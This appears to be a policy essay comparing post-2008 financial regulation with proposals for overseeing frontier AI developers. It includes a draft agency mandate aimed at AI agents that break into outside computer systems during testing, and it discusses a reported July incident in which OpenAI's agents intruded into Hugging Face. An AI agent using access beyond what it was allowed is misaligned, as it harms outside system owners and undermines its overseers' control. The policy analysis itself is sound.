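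*Regulatory governance of the digital economy*, a 2026 working paper by Paech and Cohen for the OECD, compares financial regulation with the regulation of digital markets in general. LSE's *Governing the digital economy demands a post-financial crisis scale of commitment* (2026) says the paper draws on eighteen case studies. It identifies six difficulties shared by both fields: supervisors know less than firms, fail to recognise systemic risk, adapt slowly, intervene after practices are entrenched, struggle to make rules effective, and coordinate poorly across borders.

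Paech's *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment* recommends that regulators require information before they need it, act before harm occurs, and apply the same rules to activities that create the same risks. It also stresses that the reforms after 2008 were costly because they needed skilled supervisors and new data systems. This lesson applies well to the AI Office, which began enforcement with 36 people evaluating models.

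The case studies come from finance, so they can show what helped there but not whether it would help with AI. Paech also credits advance preparation for making the treatment of Silicon Valley Bank more orderly than the improvised rescues of 2008. That seems too generous, because the government decided over a weekend to protect deposits above the insurance limit, and the Federal Reserve set up a new lending programme.

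Paech also acknowledges that financial supervisors could agree after 2008 that they wanted stability, whereas governments disagree about privacy, competition and free expression online. Governments may find it easier to agree on extreme dangers. ICT4Peace (2026) proposes binding international rules only for risks such as loss of control over AI and its misuse for biological harm, much as countries agreed on common standards for the banks whose failure would endanger everyone.

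Mendonca and Baily aim more narrowly to protect the financial system from failures at AI companies. They would have regulators identify the AI, cloud and chip companies that finance depends on, require those companies to have backup systems, and test whether banks could survive losing one of them. They would also limit how much a financial firm could rely on a single AI provider.

These measures are sensible against outages and shared errors, but they would do little about a model that works perfectly and helps an attacker, since a backup would keep the same model available. Mendonca and Baily also cite a fall in bank failures as proof that the post-2008 reforms worked. This is weak evidence because failures usually fall after a crisis, though stronger capital probably helped. They think the financial danger is manageable and worry more about lost jobs.

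### The case against new oversight

In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) distinguishes regulating AI's uses within a country, which he considers feasible and already under way, from regulating development at the global frontier. He argues that structural features of frontier development weaken the usual regulatory tools. One country's rules can slow its own developers without stopping developers elsewhere.

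The crisis also offers a good reason not to fix numerical thresholds for AI too soon. The capital rules treated AAA mortgage securities as safe, which encouraged many banks to buy the same assets. An early AI safety standard could likewise lead every developer to pass the same test and overlook the same danger. That risk is a poor reason to delay collecting information, however. The Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) quotes Nat Purser, whose organisation supports mandatory audits, as saying that oversight becomes harder as models grow more powerful.

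New rules might also protect large companies from competition, because the fixed cost of compliance matters less to a firm with billions in revenue. Mehta lists this as a risk of his own proposal. The usual answer is to exempt smaller firms. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a proposal to regulate large developers as companies instead of regulating particular models or uses. Anthropic's framework would cover a developer only if it trains models above a certain size and also has annual AI revenue above $500 million or a research budget above $1 billion. Exemptions help, but someone has to decide which firms qualify. Thomas warns that established developers would try to set the boundary of a FINRA-style body to suit themselves, and proposes that a government supervisor set it instead.

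FINRA itself has critics. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that FINRA is unconstitutional, so an AI version would be too. Thomas tries to address this kind of objection by requiring the government to approve every rule, but the law is unsettled. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) notes the complaint that such bodies are opaque and unaccountable, but supports one for AI because ordinary federal rulemaking is slow. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also has doubts about copying FINRA, but agrees that the risks are real and that existing government institutions are poorly equipped to evaluate them.

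A government could also abuse its powers over developers. Mehta warns that officials might use safety reports for surveillance or to punish companies that fall out of favour. He would limit what the government could do with the information and make the system expire unless legislators renewed it. Financial reformers worried mostly about supervisors who were too close to the firms, but a supervisor of AI developers could be just as dangerous if it were too close to the president.

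### A mandate for one AI risk

The table lists what an agency would need to take responsibility for a single danger: an AI agent in training, testing or internal use entering someone else's computer system without permission. The wording is illustrative. The last column gives the weakness at AIG that each clause is meant to avoid.

| Clause | Draft | What happened at AIG |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | The agency must protect the owners of outside systems and the people whose data they hold, whether or not they are the developer's customers. | The law directed the OTS towards the thrift, not towards the firms that would suffer if AIG failed. |
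| Coverage | The rules apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, to contractors that test those models and to cloud providers that host the tests. | The OTS relied on state reports about the insurers where it could. |
| Information before a test | A developer or contractor must give seven days' notice of any test of hacking ability. Examiners may try to break the barriers around it. | Examiners accepted AIGFP's simulations, although they knew its main systems could not detect the risk. |
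| Information after an incident | Anyone covered must report within 24 hours of having reason to suspect an intrusion. The agency must tell the system's owner within another 24. | The OTS called the swaps low-risk two weeks before the first large demand for collateral. |
| Duty to act | Within 72 hours of a report from any source, the director must order a halt, impose conditions or give written reasons for doing neither. | Texas described its concerns about securities lending, and the OTS did not follow up. |
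| Power to act | The director may halt a test without proving that it threatens the developer or would cause a set amount of damage. | The OTS's clearest power to restrict the parent depended on a danger to the thrift. |
| Outside check | An independent inspector may enter without the agency's consent and must report missed deadlines to Congress. | No other American supervisor had the power to examine AIGFP. |

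Anthropic's draft bill sets a much higher threshold for action. According to Baker Botts, the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model only if it foresaw a near-term disaster on the scale set in California's law (over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or damage above $1 billion). This threshold protects companies from arbitrary orders, but the Hugging Face break-in would probably not have met it. The milder power in the table covers a single test, so a mistaken order would do much less harm than taking a product off the market. A developer should still be able to appeal quickly to a court.

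The 24-hour deadline would not have helped much in July, because OpenAI did not trace the attack to its agents until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. Advance notice might have helped, because the agency would have had a list of recent hacking tests when Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and could have told each developer to check its records that day. To prevent the attack, though, examiners would have had to find the weakness in OpenAI's barriers before the test began.

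At AIG, too, a better mandate would have removed the legal doubts about the OTS's role, and a duty to reply would have made it harder to ignore Texas, but neither would have made an examiner ask what AIG would owe if CDO prices fell. That required someone with the skill and time to challenge AIGFP's model. Thomas puts the annual pay of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million, so a team of 30 would cost about $30 million a year in pay alone.

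A mandate this narrow would leave other dangers, such as help with biological weapons, to someone else. A broader mandate would cover more but might be harder to enforce. The SEC's programme for investment banks had a goal that broad and no measure of whether the programme met it. If the mandate named a single risk, Congress could at least check how many intrusions occurred, how quickly the agency learned of them and what it did next.
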